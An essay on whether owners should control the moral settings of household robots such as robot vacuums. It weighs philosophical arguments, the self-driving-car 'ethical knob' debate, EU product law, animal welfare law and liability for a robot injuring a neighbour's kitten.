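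Misselhorn's alternative is a "moral avatar", a robot that represents its user's moral character. Its designers fix a list of relevant values, such as health, privacy and autonomy, and the user decides how to rank them. The robot asks about scenarios, such as how soon it should intervene if the user stops moving, and infers the ranking from the answers. It keeps adjusting the ranking afterwards, and the user can overrule it at any time. Misselhorn sees an advantage in asking people directly, because watching their behaviour might violate the privacy they want the robot to respect.

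Much of this applies to a vacuum cleaner. Two careful people can know the same facts about spiders and still disagree about how much a small chance of pain matters, and an engineer has no special authority to settle the disagreement for them. *The CARE-MOMO in Florence* likewise defends the sliders on the care robot Lio on the grounds that they support the patient's autonomy.

But Misselhorn limits the right, giving it special weight where the decision mainly affects the user and other people's moral claims are secondary. This limit matters for animals. When a robot vacuums up a spider, the spider dies and the owner gets a slightly cleaner floor, so the decision mainly affects the spider.

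Misselhorn also writes that a care robot should disregard a user's preference for injuring people or animals, even if the injury would add to the user's well-being. Read literally, this rules out vacuuming up spiders to reassure somebody who fears them. A narrower reading would rule out only acting on a wish to see an animal hurt, not harm that the user accepts for another reason. She makes the remark in passing, while criticising robots that consider only well-being, and does not say which reading she intends.

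Transparency is a weaker argument for user control. Many robot vacuum owners have probably never thought about spiders, and a menu entry might make them realise that the robot kills some. A manufacturer could give them the same information in a list of fixed rules, though, so transparency is a reason to publish the rules, whoever sets them. A menu has the small advantage that people must read an entry before they can change it.

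### The animal has no say

The most direct objection to Bendel's first premise is that the robot affects animals, which have no influence over its settings. One reply is that people already decide for animals, including what a cat eats, which vet it sees and whether it lives indoors. The person who lives with a cat also usually knows best what it needs.

This is a good reply for the cat, because its owner decides on its behalf and has reason to want it unharmed. But an owner who wants a spider gone has a conflict of interest and cannot also speak for the spider.

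Another reply is that the spider has no say under a fixed rule either, since manufacturers have to please customers and legislators have to please voters. So the objection shows that whoever decides has to consider the animal's interests, but not that somebody other than the owner should decide. Some owners will consider those interests better than the manufacturer would.

Whether letting users choose their robot's moral settings helps animals depends on the rule the manufacturer would otherwise set. Suppose 30% of buyers would set their robots to go round spiders and 70% would set them to vacuum spiders up. If all the robots would otherwise vacuum up spiders, giving users the choice protects spiders in 30% of homes. If all the robots would otherwise go round them, it removes that protection in 70% of homes.

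### When residents disagree and guests never agreed

Bendel's first premise refers to "residents and owners", but his second refers to one owner. In a home where one person wants spiders spared and another wants them gone, the robot cannot act as both of them would.

Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes an attempt to write rules for a home whose members have conflicting wishes. The organisers designed a virtual household of a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The home also contained alcohol, confidential documents and a handgun. Seven teams attempted the task, but only one submitted a full entry, in which the robot acts as an extension of the mother.

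If the boyfriend asks this robot for an alcoholic drink, it refuses unless the mother makes the request. If the daughter asks it to give the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room, it refuses because chocolate could harm the dog, so the dog gets some protection without expressing a preference. Giving the mother the final say is reasonable for alcohol and handguns, since she is responsible for her daughter, but it is less obvious why her view of spiders should count for more than her daughter's.

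Eleven judges evaluated the entry, and one question the organisers suggested was how well it considered everyone's ethical perspectives. Relying on the mother's approval seems weak on that point, but it has the advantage that everyone in the household can predict whose view will prevail.

Even when residents seem to agree, some may not have consented. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) describe several kinds of consent, most of them from tort law, which deals with civil wrongs. They think robot designers could also use these distinctions for everyday behaviour. The table applies them to a robot vacuum.

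| Kind of consent | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A resident reads the spider setting and agrees to it |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but others reasonably believe so | A resident silently objects while the owner changes the setting |
| Presumed | Nobody asked, but the person would have agreed | The robot cleans around a visitor's chair |
| Constructive | The law treats a reasonable act as permitted, even if the person objects | The robot stops because a paw may be caught, although the owner orders it to continue |
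| Reluctant | The person gives in without really wanting to | A child stops arguing about spiders because the adult paid for the robot |

Apparent consent may excuse an act, but Sarathy and colleagues hold that the act is still morally wrong. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't assume that the person who installs the app speaks for everyone in the home. The app could ask each resident separately about the few settings on which families are likely to differ. This would reveal any disagreement before the robot acts on one person's view, though it would not resolve it.

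Guests are mostly a minor problem, because they can be presumed to consent to small, customary intrusions, probably including a robot humming in the next room. A guest who would be upset to see the robot kill a spider has a reason to complain, but hosts do many things at home that guests dislike.

A guest's dog is a more serious problem. The host may have set the robot to pass close to a cat that is used to it, but the guest has never seen the settings menu and would probably not agree to the robot treating a nervous dog that way. A simple remedy would be a visitor button that switches every setting to its most protective level for the day.

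The old legal maxim behind the idea of consent, "to a willing person no injury is done", covers only injury to the person who consents. If every resident and guest agreed to let the robot hit the cat, their agreement would settle the dispute between them, but it would not make hitting the cat acceptable.

### What an owner does by switch and by hand

Bendel's second premise is that the robot does what its owner would do. *Development of a Morality Menu*, an announcement of the menu project, makes the stronger claim that the machine does so "in detail".

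A single switch cannot reproduce that detail. Suppose a household encounters 40 spiders in a year, and the owner would vacuum up 16 near the bed and carry the other 24 outside. A robot with one switch for spiders would kill all 40 or none, even if it recognised every spider correctly. More settings could help, such as a separate rule for the bedroom, but the owner's decisions may also depend on the spider's size or on how tired the owner is.

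Setting a switch is also a different act from vacuuming up a spider. A person with a vacuum hose has to find the spider, look at it and move the hose towards it, and can change their mind at any point. Someone who sets a switch makes one decision for every spider in the coming years and may see none of them. Owners might therefore permit deaths that they would not have caused themselves.

There is little direct evidence for this worry in this case. Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) note that people may reason in a more utilitarian way about abstract moral dilemmas. A menu entry is more abstract than a live spider, so an owner might weigh the consequences more coolly in the app. That need not be worse for the spider, since someone who would grab the hose in a panic might calmly choose to let the robot go around the spider.

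A diary study could test whether people choose differently for a robot than they do for themselves. For three months before receiving a robot, owners would record what they did with each spider they found. They would then set the switch, and researchers could compare the setting with the diary. If most people who usually carried spiders outside chose "vacuum up", the second premise would be false for them.

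Some people may object to delegating moral decisions to a machine at all. In Kant's view, a person exercises autonomy by choosing and acting on moral principles, so delegating these decisions might seem to give up some of that autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where its users cannot act themselves, and that setting it up requires them to think about their values. Her reply covers an owner who is at work when the robot finds a spider, but not one who is in the room and could easily catch it.

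### Whether a menu makes killing a matter of taste

In most apps, a spider setting would appear near the controls for suction power and the robot's voice. People set those to suit themselves and don't have to justify their choices. Placing a choice about killing among them might suggest that it needs no justification either. The manufacturer also implies that it considers "vacuum up" acceptable by offering it as an ordinary option.

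Defenders of the menu can answer that ordinary vacuum cleaners already kill spiders without anyone choosing it, while a switch at least presents the death as something a person can prevent. This is a good answer if the robot would otherwise vacuum up everything, but not if it would otherwise avoid all animals.

The manufacturer could reduce the problem by putting the animal settings on their own page and leaving out any choice that no decent reason supports, such as driving towards a cat. Users are less likely to conclude that any treatment of animals is acceptable if a thoughtful person might defend every option they see.

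### The dispute over ethics settings in cars

Writers on self-driving cars have argued for more than a decade about whether passengers should decide beforehand whom the car will protect in an unavoidable accident. In the standard example, the car kills one or more pedestrians if it stays on course and kills its passenger if it swerves.

Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, objects that such a setting makes users answerable for the outcome. He thinks a manufacturer that leaves the choice to its customers in the hope of escaping blame only shifts the responsibility, without bringing anyone closer to meeting it. He adds that an injury caused by the setting may be premeditated if the user foresaw it. Someone choosing a setting at home has time to deliberate, unlike a driver who swerves in a panic.

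*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) summarises Jason Millar's 2015 view that technologies can act as moral proxies, which carry out moral choices for people. Millar argued that users should keep responsibility for those choices and that designers should offer them the options where they reasonably can.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor consider what would follow if a self-driving car had an "ethical knob". At one end the car favours other people, in the middle it treats all lives equally, and at the other end it favours its passengers. They think a compulsory impartial setting might put people off self-driving cars, even if the cars were safer overall. They expect manufacturers, if free to choose, to favour passengers because passengers are the customers. With a knob, a parent could also change the setting when a child is on board.

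The knob can have intermediate positions. If x is the weight of the passenger's life, the weight of the other person's life is 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the action with the lower result. In one of their examples, x is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 0.9 probability of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28, so the car would stay on course.

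Extreme settings give disturbing results. A passenger who values their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's would have the car kill the stranger for certain to avoid a 2% risk of dying. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and want legislation or the courts to limit how far passengers may favour themselves.

Gogoll and Müller argue that all self-driving cars should have the same mandatory ethics setting, because letting people choose their own would leave everyone worse off. Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that they see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all do so.

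Suppose every unavoidable accident is a choice between one passenger and three pedestrians, and everyone has a one in a million chance of being the passenger and a three in a million chance of being one of the pedestrians. Impartial cars save the pedestrians, and selfish cars save the passenger. The table gives one person's risk of death, in millionths.

| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
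|---|---|---|
| My car is impartial | 1 | 4 |
| My car is selfish | 0 | 3 |

Making my car selfish lowers my risk by one in a million, whatever other people do. But if everyone does this, each person's risk is three in a million, when it could have been one in a million. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require the setting that minimises harm to everyone.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory moral settings for self-driving cars. He thinks most personal settings would be selfish and would use other people merely as a means of saving the passenger. Someone who orders a pizza can presume that the driver agrees to deliver it, but not that the driver agrees to be killed by the customer's car. He argues that a mandatory setting also sacrifices people without their consent, and takes the decision away from the individual. He does not think a democratic vote would solve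 this, because a majority can be morally wrong. He wants cars to have no rules for choosing one human life over another.

### Which arguments apply in the living room

Gogoll and Müller's argument does not apply to robot vacuums. My neighbour's spider setting does not change how clean my floor is or put me at risk, so nobody has to become less kind to spiders in self-defence. Their argument also depends on drivers sometimes being pedestrians, which gives drivers a self-interested reason to accept an impartial rule. Owners have no such reason to accept a rule protecting spiders, because they will never be spiders. A mandatory rule would have to rest on concern for the spiders themselves, and an owner who lacks that concern would gain nothing from it.

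Self-preservation is not a reason to let owners set a robot vacuum's moral preferences. Contissa and colleagues give passengers a say partly because the law may excuse people who save their own lives, while a programmer choosing between strangers may have no such excuse. They also discuss an accident in which the passenger is in no danger and the car can hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. They think the knob should make no difference in that case and the car should minimise deaths. A robot vacuum is more like this case, because the owner's life is never at stake.

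The mathematics of the knob does carry over. Let x be the weight of a needless stop and 1 − x the weight of harming an animal. If p is the probability that the object ahead is an animal, the earlier rule for when to stop becomes

p > x.

The knob's position is therefore the probability at which the robot stops. The earlier ladybird threshold of 3.2% corresponds to x = 0.032. An owner who set the knob to 0.5 would be treating a needless stop and a harmed ladybird as equally bad, and the robot would stop only if the object was more likely than not to be a ladybird.

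In one respect, the case for limiting users' control over moral settings is stronger for household robots than for self-driving cars, even though a pedestrian matters far more than a cat. A robot's owner would lose only a few minutes of cleaning to spare an animal from injury, while a car's passenger may be choosing between their own life and a pedestrian's.

Lin's point about foresight also applies here, perhaps more clearly than on the road. Most passengers will never have the accident they chose a setting for, while an owner who chooses "vacuum up" for spiders can expect the robot to do so several times a year. The owner is morally answerable for those deaths. If the app has explained that the robot sometimes mistakes beetles for spiders, the owner shares responsibility for the beetles too. Lin treats this as an objection to settings, but someone who sincerely believes that spiders don't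 matter may be willing to answer for killing them.

Bracanović's arguments need more adjustment to cover animals. One relies on the principle against using others merely as means, which protects persons, and Kant did not count animals as persons. But Bracanović also uses the utilitarian demand for impartiality, which extends to any animal that can suffer. This demand counts against a setting that ignores a lizard's pain just because the owner does not feel it.

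His own solution is hard to copy indoors, because a robot with no rules about animals still kills the small ones. The nearest equivalent would be a robot that avoids every animal it detects without ranking them. That would be fairer to spiders than LADYBIRD's exception, but it would also spare pests such as clothes moths.

Millar's argument works best for settings that mostly affect the people in the home, such as how often the robot sends messages or whether it skips cleaning a room while the cat is asleep there. It is weaker when the owner's convenience is the only reason for harming an animal.

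### What users want

The best-known evidence comes from surveys about self-driving cars. Contissa and colleagues describe three online surveys that Bonnefon and others conducted in June 2015. Participants were comfortable with the idea of cars that minimised the number of deaths, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Most seemed to disapprove of laws that would require cars to minimise deaths. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

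These answers concern imagined accidents and reflect a fear of death that people don't have about floor cleaning. But they do show that people can approve of a rule in general and want a different one for themselves. People might similarly tell a researcher that robots should spare spiders, then choose "vacuum up" at home. A manufacturer that relied on a survey could therefore overestimate how many customers would use the protective setting.

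Robohub invited readers to judge the mother-centred robot in a poll and to say what they would consider appropriate in their own homes. The published invitation includes no results. The second question is the right one for a spider setting, although people who answer a poll on a robotics website are unlikely to represent robot owners in general.

A manufacturer could learn more by varying the default at random. Half of the new owners would receive a robot set to go around spiders, and the other half one set to vacuum them up. The manufacturer would describe the setting to both groups in the same words. Suppose 10% of each group changed it. Then 90% of the first group would be sparing spiders, compared with 10% of the second, and neither figure would show what owners want. If about 60% of both groups ended up sparing spiders, their choices would reflect a real preference. The second group's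 robots would kill spiders for the sake of the experiment, but no more than ordinary robot vacuums do.

### What each side must concede

Defenders of user control must give up Bendel's first premise as he states it. The residents' morality is the only one that counts when a setting affects nobody else, but a rule about animals always affects an animal that may have interests. Defenders can still argue that where informed people disagree about those interests, as they do about spiders, the owner is as well placed to decide as the manufacturer. They must also accept that a switch only roughly reproduces the owner's morality, and that one resident's choice may not reflect the views of the whole household.

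A fixed rule set by the manufacturer or the state also reflects somebody's moral view. A rule to vacuum up spiders would override owners who would have spared them, and would leave the animals worse off than if owners could choose. Supporters of a fixed rule also can't use the prisoner's dilemma argument from the debate about self-driving cars to show that a common rule would benefit every owner.

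The two sides disagree much less about the cat. Misselhorn's avatar works within a list of values that its users do not choose, and Contissa and colleagues want to limit the knob. In the family with the beetle-loving child, both approaches would let the residents choose what the robot does about spiders, but not whether it may run into the cat.

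## Rules the user cannot change, and who answers for harm

A rule against running into the cat protects the cat only if the owner can't switch it off. Locking the rule takes that decision away from customers, but a manufacturer that lets them switch it off may have to justify doing so after an accident. The law gives some guidance on both choices, though legislators wrote little of it for robot vacuums.

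### What product safety law requires

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It aims for a high level of protection for people and, "where appropriate", for domestic animals and property. If a machine meets every technical requirement and still endangers domestic animals, a member state can make the manufacturer remove the risk, withdraw the machine or recall it.

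The regulation does not define "domestic animals". In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add only that the term includes farm animals. The term clearly covers cats and excludes wild ladybirds, but whether it covers pet lizards is less certain.

Most robot vacuums fall outside the regulation because it excludes household appliances covered by either of two older laws, the Low Voltage Directive and the Radio Equipment Directive. The recitals give a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example of radio equipment, and a robot vacuum with an app is much like it. Both directives also protect domestic animals. Under the Low Voltage Directive, *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), equipment must meet the expected mechanical requirements so that it does not endanger these animals.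 The directive also requires protection against non-electrical dangers "revealed by experience". A brush that catches tails would be one, but such dangers are hard to identify if nobody records the injuries.

The simplest robots may face the most detailed rules. A robot with no radio and a 14-volt battery falls outside both the Radio Equipment Directive and the Low Voltage Directive, which starts at 75 volts for direct current. On a literal reading, the Machinery Regulation therefore covers it.

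Those rules are a useful model for the other robots. A manufacturer must first design hazards out, then guard against the ones that remain, then warn users about any that are left. It must plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour" and prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazardous situation. If this applied to cats, no manufacturer could offer a switch that lets the robot run into them. But most of the detailed requirements refer to people, and the rules include the words "where appropriate", so a manufacturer could argue that a switch endangering only cats is allowed.

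### What the safety standards leave out

Manufacturers usually show that a product is safe by testing it against a technical standard. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. It deals mainly with hazards to people but includes domestic animals "where appropriate", grouping them with property as "safety-related objects".

The draft revision that members voted on, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), instead limits its scope "primarily to human safety", and the scope no longer mentions animals. It also excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards. The catalogue entry for the revision, ISO's *Robotics*, describes a final draft in the approval phase, while a testing company's webinar notice, Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition.

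Robot vacuums fall under the part of IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026) that covers vacuum cleaners, including automatic battery-operated ones. The standard's scope is the common hazards that appliances present to "all persons in and around the home", and it mentions animals only because the standard also covers vacuum cleaners for grooming them. The European version of the previous edition, CENELEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2023), has a clause on stability and mechanical hazards but no clause heading on animals. An individual requirement could still mention animals, but the standard's published scope does not include the protection of domestic animals that the directives provide for.

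In December 2024 the IEC was drafting another part of *Household and similar electrical appliances*, for pet care appliances. Getting a standard is easier for a machine designed to be used on dogs than for one that only comes into contact with them by accident, because the first kind is named for its use on pets.

### What animal welfare law forbids

Product law limits what companies may sell, and animal welfare law limits what people may do to animals, including with a robot. The table compares three sets of rules in simplified form.

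| | England and Wales | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals covered | Vertebrates of domesticated kinds, under human control or not living wild | All animals, but the main criminal offence covers only vertebrates | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and some crustaceans |
| Insects and spiders | No | Yes, with weaker protection | No |
| Needless suffering | An offence | An offence | An offence |
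| Needless killing | Not in itself, if the method is humane | A crime for vertebrates | An offence if cruel or wanton |

The *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering. A person can commit the offence by failing to act, if they knew or should reasonably have known that suffering was likely, and they need not own the animal. The law firm Wheldon Law describes the test as whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, and whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have behaved that way. An owner who lets the robot run into a cat every morning to save a few minutes would struggle to pass that test.

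The Act covers only vertebrates, so it leaves out insects and spiders. This restriction was deliberate, since the offence was otherwise intended to replicate the protection in a 1911 law, according to the official commentary on the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*. Ministers can add invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can feel pain or suffer. The bumblebee experiments are the kind of evidence they would need. A separate 2022 law recognises crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient but does not make it an offence to harm them.

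On paper, German law protects even a house spider, because it forbids harming any animal without a good reason. Saving a wool coat from moths is probably a good reason. Disliking spiders is a weaker one, though a prosecution over a single spider is hard to imagine.

All three countries penalise needlessly making a cat suffer, but they differ on spiders. A manufacturer that sells across Europe can therefore cite the law to justify a rule about cats that users cannot change, but it has much less legal support for such a rule about spiders.

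### Locked, adjustable and free settings

Legal protection is only a starting point, because a law may lag behind the evidence. A manufacturer can decide which settings users may change by asking how badly an animal could suffer under each one and whether any household would have a good reason to accept that suffering.

- A rule is **locked** if changing it could seriously harm an animal that can clearly suffer, and no household has a good enough reason to change it.
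- A setting is **adjustable with a protective default** if it could harm an animal but informed people disagree about the harm, or homes differ in ways the manufacturer can't foresee.
- A setting is **free** if every available choice leaves animals at least as well protected as the locked rules and defaults do.

The next table places ten settings. Nobody has tested this division with users.

| Setting | Place | Reason | Objection |
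|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a cat or dog, or go round it | Locked on | A collision can hurt the animal, and no household needs one | The robot may keep avoiding a toy cat |
| Cut the power when a brush jams | Locked on | Another turn could injure a trapped paw | It will stop for every sock too |
| Chase a dog off the sofa | Not offered | It works by frightening the dog | Owners may train their dogs, some by harsher means |
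| Steer by phone with animal stopping off | Not offered | It makes teasing a pet easy | The robot may be stuck in a corner behind a cat |
| Distance from a resting cat | Adjustable; one metre | Cats and corridors differ | Owners tend to underrate fear |
| Run while a pet is alone | Adjustable; off at first | Some pets sleep through it and others panic | Many people buy the robot to clean while they are out |
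| Suck up spiders | Adjustable; go round | Informed people disagree about whether spiders suffer | A spider's life should not depend on the householder's taste |
| Suck up clothes moths | Adjustable; go round | Damage can justify killing, but the robot may have the wrong insect | The default protects a pest |
| Send a message about each insect | Free | It mainly affects how often the phone buzzes | Without a message, nobody carries the ladybird outside |
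| Skip any room with a pet in it | Free | The animal gets more protection than it would otherwise | Fleas do well in a room that nobody vacuums |

The most practical objection to a locked rule is that the robot may mistake a toy cat for a real one. If it refuses to clean under the table because of a plush animal, the owner will want a way around the rule. The app could show the owner a picture and let them confirm that this object, in this place, is a toy. The exception should lapse as soon as the object moves, because a real cat may lie down in the same spot. This is much narrower than letting the owner turn off the stopping rule for every cat in the home.

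A disc-shaped robot can't get onto a sofa, but it could drive at the sofa and sound an alarm to get a dog off it, and a robot with an arm could push the dog. Keeping fur off the cushions is a legitimate aim, though a blanket would do it more cheaply. A dog that misreads the alarm may become frightened of the robot everywhere in the flat. Someone training a dog can see that it is cowering and stop, but the robot can't reliably tell when the dog has had enough. If robots could one day recognise fear as well as a good trainer does, the case for leaving this function out would be weaker.

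The hardest setting to decide on is whether owners can let the robot run while a pet is alone. Locking it off would avoid the risk of a paw getting trapped with nobody there to free it, but would also take away the robot's main use for many owners, including those whose cats sleep through it. The setting could stay off until the owner has watched several runs, and then become available with a reminder about escape routes. Anyone who keeps a pet in England or Wales also has a legal duty to protect it from suffering, so the owner can't leave this judgement entirely to the app.

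An animal rights advocate could reasonably ask why owners can change the rule that spares spiders but not the rule that spares cats. One reason is that it is uncertain whether spiders suffer. The other is that locking the spider rule would prevent only some deaths, because some owners would use an ordinary vacuum cleaner instead. By contrast, hardly anyone would run a machine into a cat by hand because the robot had refused.

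### Do locks impose the manufacturer's morality?

Some owners will object that a company shouldn't enforce its moral views in their homes. A rule that protects the cat, and that the owner can't change, restricts the owner for the cat's sake. People often call such rules paternalistic, but paternalism means restricting people for their own good. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, thought that preventing harm to others was the only good reason to restrict someone's freedom. He also thought the state may prevent cruelty to animals, even in a person's own home.

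Customers already accept safety locks on appliances. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, whatever the user thinks about the risk, and few people see this as the manufacturer imposing its morality.

But everyone agrees that microwaves burn people, while people disagree about how a robot should treat spiders. A company that felt strongly about spiders could use the same reasoning to lock the rule for them. It could also lock whichever rules looked best in its advertising. Customers can't vote a manufacturer out, and if the few large brands all made the same choice, buying a different robot would not help. Parliaments and standards committees have a better claim to decide what every owner must accept, since they have to hear objections first. Until they decide, a manufacturer should lock only the rules it can defend to people who don't share its general views about animals.

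That keeps the list short. The manufacturer should also publish the list before selling the robot, and should not add to it later without good cause. If someone buys a robot that vacuums up spiders and an update stops it from doing so, they have a fair complaint even if the new rule is better. They would have no fair complaint about an update that stops the robot from injuring cats, because they had no good claim to the old behaviour.

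### The neighbour's kitten

Suppose a manufacturer lets users turn off the setting that makes its robot stop for animals, and a separate company supplied the software that recognises them. An owner turns the setting off because the robot keeps stopping in front of a toy cat. Her flatmate later leaves the balcony door open when they both go to work. The robot starts while they are out, the neighbour's kitten wanders in, and the brush injures its paw. The vet charges €1,200.

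The neighbour can claim the vet's bill because the law of damages treats a kitten much like property. For animals, German law allows a claim for treatment that costs considerably more than the animal would sell for. The claim compensates the neighbour for the loss but doesn't cover the kitten's pain. If the kitten had been a stray, nobody might have been able to bring a claim.

**The manufacturer** is the obvious target for a product liability claim. The neighbour has to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. The difference matters for small claims, because German law under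 the 1985 directive deducts the first €500 of property damage, which would leave the neighbour with €700. The new directive has no such deduction.

Whether the robot was defective is open to argument. The neighbour would say that somebody was bound to use the switch and that a safer design, such as an exception for one toy, would have cost very little. The manufacturer would answer that it warned the owner, and that many cheaper robots can't recognise cats at all. That defence might lead a company to conclude that it is safer not to offer animal stopping, but a court need not reward a company for leaving it out. What people are entitled to expect changes with the products on sale, so once most robots avoid cats, one that doesn't may be defective too, although the existence of a better product is not enough by itself to prove a defect.

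If the robot was defective, the owner's part in the accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the neighbour. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the owner afterwards. It could also be liable in negligence if, for example, it did nothing after learning from complaints that owners were turning off animal stopping because toys triggered it.

**The owner** didn't make the robot, and she used a switch that came with it, so product liability does not apply to her, but negligence might. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the injury and taken precautions. If the kitten had visited every day that week, she should have put the toy in a cupboard and left the robot's stopping function on. Her decision looks much less careless if no cat had ever come into the flat. The same facts would matter for the criminal offence in England and Wales.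 The kitten is a protected animal, but the prosecution would have to show that she ought to have known it was likely to suffer.

**The flatmate** left a door open, which is not careless in itself. He may be liable if he knew that the robot's stopping setting was off and that the kitten often came in, because then he helped create the danger. If he had only known about the setting and said nothing, English law would usually not have required him to speak up. He would still have had a moral reason to mention it, since doing so would have taken almost no effort.

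**The software supplier** will say that its program was not running. That is a good defence if the program works, since nothing in it caused the injury. The defence is weak if an update from the supplier had disabled the stopping function, or if the program mistook so many objects for cats that owners predictably stopped using it. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, and a supplier can be liable for a defective component alongside the manufacturer. In Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies, the law on software supplied on its own is less clear.

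Moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided the same way as financial liability. Lin's point that users are responsible for what they foresaw when they chose a setting fits the owner well, but the manufacturer and supplier also made choices that put the kitten at risk. None of them can reduce their share of responsibility simply by blaming the others.

The two kinds of responsibility can also differ because of luck. Another owner might turn off her robot's stopping feature on the same day, while the kitten next door happens to stay at home. She was just as careless as the first owner, but she owes nobody anything because no harm was done.

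### What logs and warnings would change

A log can show which explanation is true. It would need to record every change to the animal settings, the account that made it, the software version, what the robot recognised and how it responded.

| What the log shows | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Stopping was off, and the robot recognised a cat | The setting probably caused the injury |
| Stopping was off, and the robot recognised nothing | The injury might have happened with stopping on |
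| Stopping was on, the robot recognised a cat and drove on | The control software failed |
| An update turned stopping off | The owner did not choose the risk |

If the robot never recognised the kitten, the owner has a defence in negligence, because it would not have stopped even if she had left stopping turned on. That does not make her decision to turn it off any wiser, since she did not know then that the robot would fail to recognise the kitten. The neighbour would consider claims against the manufacturer and the supplier instead.

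The Machinery Regulation is a guide to how long to keep such records. It requires machines to keep logs of interventions and safety software versions for five years, and machines whose behaviour can evolve to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. The regulation reserves both for authorities checking whether the machine complies, so the neighbour could not use it to demand them. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and may presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The log can leave out pictures, because an entry such as "cat, 97%, stopping off" is enough for most disputes.

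A warning would matter most when the owner moves the switch. It could read, "The robot will no longer stop for cats, including visiting ones, and its brush can injure them", and the robot would log that she saw it. She could then hardly claim that an injury was unforeseeable. The flatmate should get the same notice, since the setting affects him too.

The warning protects the manufacturer less than it might hope. A clear warning can affect what people are entitled to expect of the robot, but the owner cannot sign away the neighbour's claim by ticking a box, and the neighbour never saw the warning. If the manufacturer insists on offering the switch, it could at least make the stopping function turn back on after a single run with somebody in the room. The robot would then have stopped at ten o'clock, provided it recognised the kitten.
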